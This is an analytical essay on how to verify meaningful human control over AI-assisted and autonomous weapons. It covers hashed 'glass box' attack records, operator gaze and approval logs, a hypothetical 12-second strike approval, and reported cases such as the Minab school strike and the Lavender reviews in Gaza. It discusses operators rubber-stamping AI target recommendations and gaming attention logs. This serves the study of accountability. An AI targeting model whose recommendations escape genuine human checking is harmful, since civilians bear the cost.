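Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wanted a way to enforce a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. An inspector cannot tell from looking at a drone whether it needs a human command to fire, and an army could change the software after the inspection. They therefore proposed checking attacks afterwards. For each attack, the control station would store:

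- the video and other data on the operator's display
- a video of the operator's hands on the controls and their view of the console
- the commands that the console received
- codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander

The state would keep this record, but a device called a "glass box" would store the time and a hash, a short code calculated from the record. Changing a single bit of the record would change the hash, but nobody could reconstruct the record from the hash. An international body would collect the hashes during inspections and could later ask for the record of a suspicious attack. A second glass box on the weapon would log when it fired, which would have to be after the console issued the command.

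*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) describes a record that runs from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the command to attack. Inspectors could check attacks chosen at random or follow up on warning signs, such as reactions that seem too fast for a person. They would get the data months later, when it could no longer help an enemy. Altmann argues that the extra cost would be negligible because armed forces already routinely record their remote-control attacks.

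The scheme would provide good evidence that a person gave the command, although a hash cannot show that the original record was true. It would provide weaker evidence that the person had judged the target. Under Gubrud and Altmann's demanding standard for that judgment, commanders must hold fire unless they have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. A reviewer could use the scheme's record to judge whether the display contained enough information, but not whether anyone had read it.

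Other researchers have tracked the eyes of people supervising unmanned vehicles, but for different purposes. *Eye-Tracking Metrics for Task-Based Supervisory Control* (2015) describes a pilot study that used gaze to evaluate the interface in simulated missions with four or eight vehicles. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) assesses a decision aid that uses an eye tracker in a simulated drone system.

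GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN experts' draft of December 2025, asks states to provide understandable displays and training, reduce automation bias, and investigate incidents that may have broken the law of war. It does not require them to record operators' attention. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found a related gap in one of the Pentagon's procedures for buying software. Managers must follow general principles on responsible AI, but the procedure has no fixed step to verify, before a programme leaves the planning phase, that people will be able to oversee a targeting system.

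### What the record should contain

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a civilian design for managing AI agents, treats a human decision as evidence. It records who approved an action and with what authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any changes. A weapon log could start with the same items and, as the driving evidence suggests, add gaze, workload and software version.

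| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What the display showed, including the software's confidence | Operators cannot check information that is missing |
| Where the operator looked, for how long, and any gaps in tracking | Shows what they could have read |
| Maps, footage and messages they opened | Shows whether they looked for more evidence |
| Time available and time used | Separates a hasty operator from one with too little time |
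| Alerts, approvals and refusals | Shows how the operator responded, and any pattern over many attacks |
| Other tasks at the time | May explain why they looked elsewhere |
| Software version and settings | An update can change what an entry means |

The accuracy of the information on a weapon operator's display can matter more than where the operator looked. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) explains that the building had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated it sometime between 2013 and 2016. American investigators said US forces had probably carried out the strike. The Pentagon had not published its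 findings by mid-September, and members of Congress had asked whether AI helped identify the target. If the targeting data still marked the building as military, an operator could have read everything on the screen and still approved the attack.

### Twelve seconds to decide

In a hypothetical engagement, an operator supervises four drones. One drone's software labels a vehicle as a rocket launcher with 91% confidence, and the operator has 12 seconds to approve an attack before the vehicle enters a village. If the operator does nothing, the drone does not attack. The screen shows the label and live video, and the operator can open a map of protected sites such as hospitals.

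| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 0–2 s | Looks at another drone's screen |
| 2–3 s | Looks at the software's label |
| 3–3.5 s | Looks at the live video |
| 3.5–7 s | Looks at another drone's screen |
| 7 s | Alert: five seconds left |
| 7–8.5 s | Looks at the label again |
| 8.5–9 s | Looks at the "Approve" button and presses it |

An investigator could try to conclude from this log that the operator was present, that they looked at the information about the target, and that they checked it.

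| Conclusion | Signals that could support it | Support in this log |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Login, button press, response to the alert | Strong |
| Looked | Gaze | 2.5 seconds on the label, 0.5 on the video |
| Checked | Long look at the video, opening the map or earlier footage, questioning a colleague, correcting the software | Almost none |

The operator looked at the target information for three seconds, but spent most of that time on the software's label. The operator needed to check that label against the video and map, which could have shown it was wrong.

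The log still does not prove that the operator failed to check. They might have watched the same vehicle for 20 minutes before the software flagged it, and needed only half a second to confirm that nothing had changed. The log could show this only if it started well before the software proposed the attack. According to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, a review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021 reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. Twelve seconds of gaze data would not have been enough to do that.

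The operator may also have had too little time. Suppose a careful check requires four seconds to watch the video, three to read the map, five to review earlier footage, and one to decide and press the button. That takes 13 seconds, so even an operator who did nothing else could not finish in 12. This operator also spent 5.5 seconds on the other drones, perhaps because one needed help. In that case, the log is better evidence against the people who set the time limit and workload than against the operator.

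### Why a button press is like steering torque

Pressing "Approve" is like turning the steering wheel slightly to stop a warning. Both count as signs of engagement, but people can do either out of habit. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes the US government's argument that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment".

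Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes, in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the military's AI targeting platform at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each potential target. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", Military Times reports.

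With a secure login, a button press can show who authorised an attack, which matters for legal responsibility. In this respect it is better evidence than steering torque, but it does not show what that person knew or considered.

Refusals are more informative, especially over many attacks. Suppose 5% of the software's proposals are wrong and a careful operator catches 80% of those. The operator then refuses at least 4% of all proposals, so the chance of approving 100 in a row is at most:

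0.96¹⁰⁰ = 1.7%

An unbroken run of 100 approvals would therefore be a good reason to investigate, and finding one would not require an eye tracker. But the calculation works only if somebody knows the software's error rate. At the same hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace questioned how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its strikes.

### Failures that could carry over from cars

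Ford's BlueCruise reset its timer when the driver glanced briefly at the road. A weapon console could have the same flaw if it unlocked the "Approve" button after any look at the video, because the half-second glance in the invented engagement would count as a check. The log should therefore record the length of every look, not only a verdict such as "target viewed".

Gaze direction is easier to interpret on a console than on the road, because the position of everything the software draws on the screen is known. The tracker may still confuse small panels that are close together, and it cannot separate things that overlap. If the software draws its label on top of the vehicle in the video, the log cannot show whether the operator studied the vehicle or just read the label. A similar problem arises when a driver holds a phone in line with the road, but on a console the designer can fix it by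 moving the label.

A record of a single attack is also too short to show a habit. Altmann's proposed record would stop shortly after the command to attack, so reviewers would have to compare many attacks to learn whether an operator usually checks targets. The comparison should also include quiet periods and attacks that the operator refused.

Investigators needed Ford's help to decode the gaze data from the Mach-E. A weapon's data may be secret or belong to a contractor, and the state that holds it may be the one under investigation. The hash in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would reveal tampering, but would not make an undocumented file readable. In an example about air-traffic control, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists other ways that logging can fail, including delayed entries and data that nobody can trace from one system to another.

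Somebody also has to review the records, which Uber's managers rarely did before the Tempe crash. Lawfare's *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* proposed audits after air strikes to deter people from bypassing the official targeting process. The Pentagon's capacity for such work has since shrunk. Military Times reported that an inspector general's review released in May 2026 found the department had stopped funding a data platform on civilian harm and had lost or reassigned staff.

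### The 20-second reviews in Gaza

Reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza are a test of how much can be learned from time alone. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the military had used an AI system called Lavender to identify people to kill, according to Fortune (2024). One unnamed source said they normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The source said staff often acted only as a "rubber stamp", according to the summary in Longreads (2024).

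The Israeli military (IDF) denied this account. In a statement reprinted by the AI Incident Database, it said that it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one, and that its information systems were merely tools for analysts. The Conversation reports that it also said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. In a later statement, the IDF (2024) pointed out that the media reports relied on unidentified sources.

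If the 20-second figure is accurate, the source could have read about 80 words at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. That is enough to confirm a name and sex, but not to examine a file of raw intelligence. Somebody else may have examined the intelligence more carefully beforehand, as the military says its rules require, but the rules alone don't establish that analysts did so. The source also described only their own work, which may not represent how everyone worked.

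The source's description of the task reveals more than the 20-second figure, because confirming that a target is male does not test whether he is a fighter, however long it takes. A log of the files each reviewer opened could help settle the dispute, but a log of start and finish times could not. Yet *Signals in the Noise* (2026) presents the 20-second approvals as documented cases of people failing to oversee a system, without mentioning the denial.

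War on the Rocks makes a weaker inference from time. It calculates that a pace of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours during the war with Iran left about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. But 86 seconds is the average interval between strikes. If ten teams worked in parallel, each would have more than 14 minutes per decision. Staff may also have prepared many of the targets before the war began.

### Playing to the log

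Operators might learn to produce an acceptable log without checking targets, much as Tesla drivers learned to do just enough to keep warnings from escalating. An operator who must look at the video for three seconds before approving could stare at it while thinking about something else, which would waste a quarter of a 12-second window.

Requiring an operator to open the map would be harder to satisfy without really checking than requiring them to look at the screen, since opening the map at least displays the relevant information. Trainers could also include proposals they know are wrong in exercises. An operator who approves them is not checking well enough, even if the gaze record looks good. This tests checking more directly than gaze records do, though operators may be more careful in an exercise than on an ordinary shift.

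Constant recording could also damage trust and performance. Operators who fear punishment may cover the camera or spend scarce time making their record look good. The driving studies are a poor guide to how serious this would be, because their participants had volunteered and did not risk a court martial. An army could reduce the fear by using routine records only to train operators and spot excessive workloads. Some fear would remain, because the army could not promise to ignore the records after a possible war crime.

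### Who gets the blame?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

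An attention log could shift even more of the blame onto the operator, because it would describe the operator's last few seconds in much more detail than anyone else's decisions. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. The Modern War Institute argues that when an autonomous weapon kills civilians, it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had meaningful control, because developers designed the system and a campaign planner authorised its use in that area. Just Security divides human control among design, command and operation, and warns against assuming control that may not exist in practice.

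The best protection is to keep records of those earlier decisions too. In the invented engagement, investigators would need to know who set the 12-second limit, who assigned four drones to one person, and whether tests had shown that anyone could complete a check in that time. The records would give the operator evidence for a defence, though an organisation could still blame the operator.

The opposite risk is that a government uses a log with no visible faults to certify approvals that involved no real judgment. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators in spring 2026 that "we follow the law and humans make decisions". A record of a button press for every strike would support the claim about human decisions only in the narrowest sense. Adding evidence that the operator looked at every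 panel would make the record more persuasive without showing that anyone had questioned the software. Publishing how often operators refuse proposals, and how many planted errors they catch in exercises, would be harder to dismiss as a formality.

### Would the sensors work in the field?

Eye tracking should work better in a control room than in a car, because the operator sits at a fixed desk in steady light and no steering wheel blocks the camera. Tracking the eyes of a soldier using a tablet in a moving vehicle is much harder because of vibration, dust, sunlight and protective goggles. In Cheng and colleagues' tests in a car, sunglasses alone caused errors large enough for the estimated gaze point to miss a tablet. Eye cameras inside a headset could avoid some of these problems, but they can slip when the wearer moves.

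The console can record the rest of the log even if the eye tracker fails: what it displayed, which files the operator opened, how much time they had and what they decided. Reviewers could answer more of the questions about the invented engagement from these entries than from gaze data.
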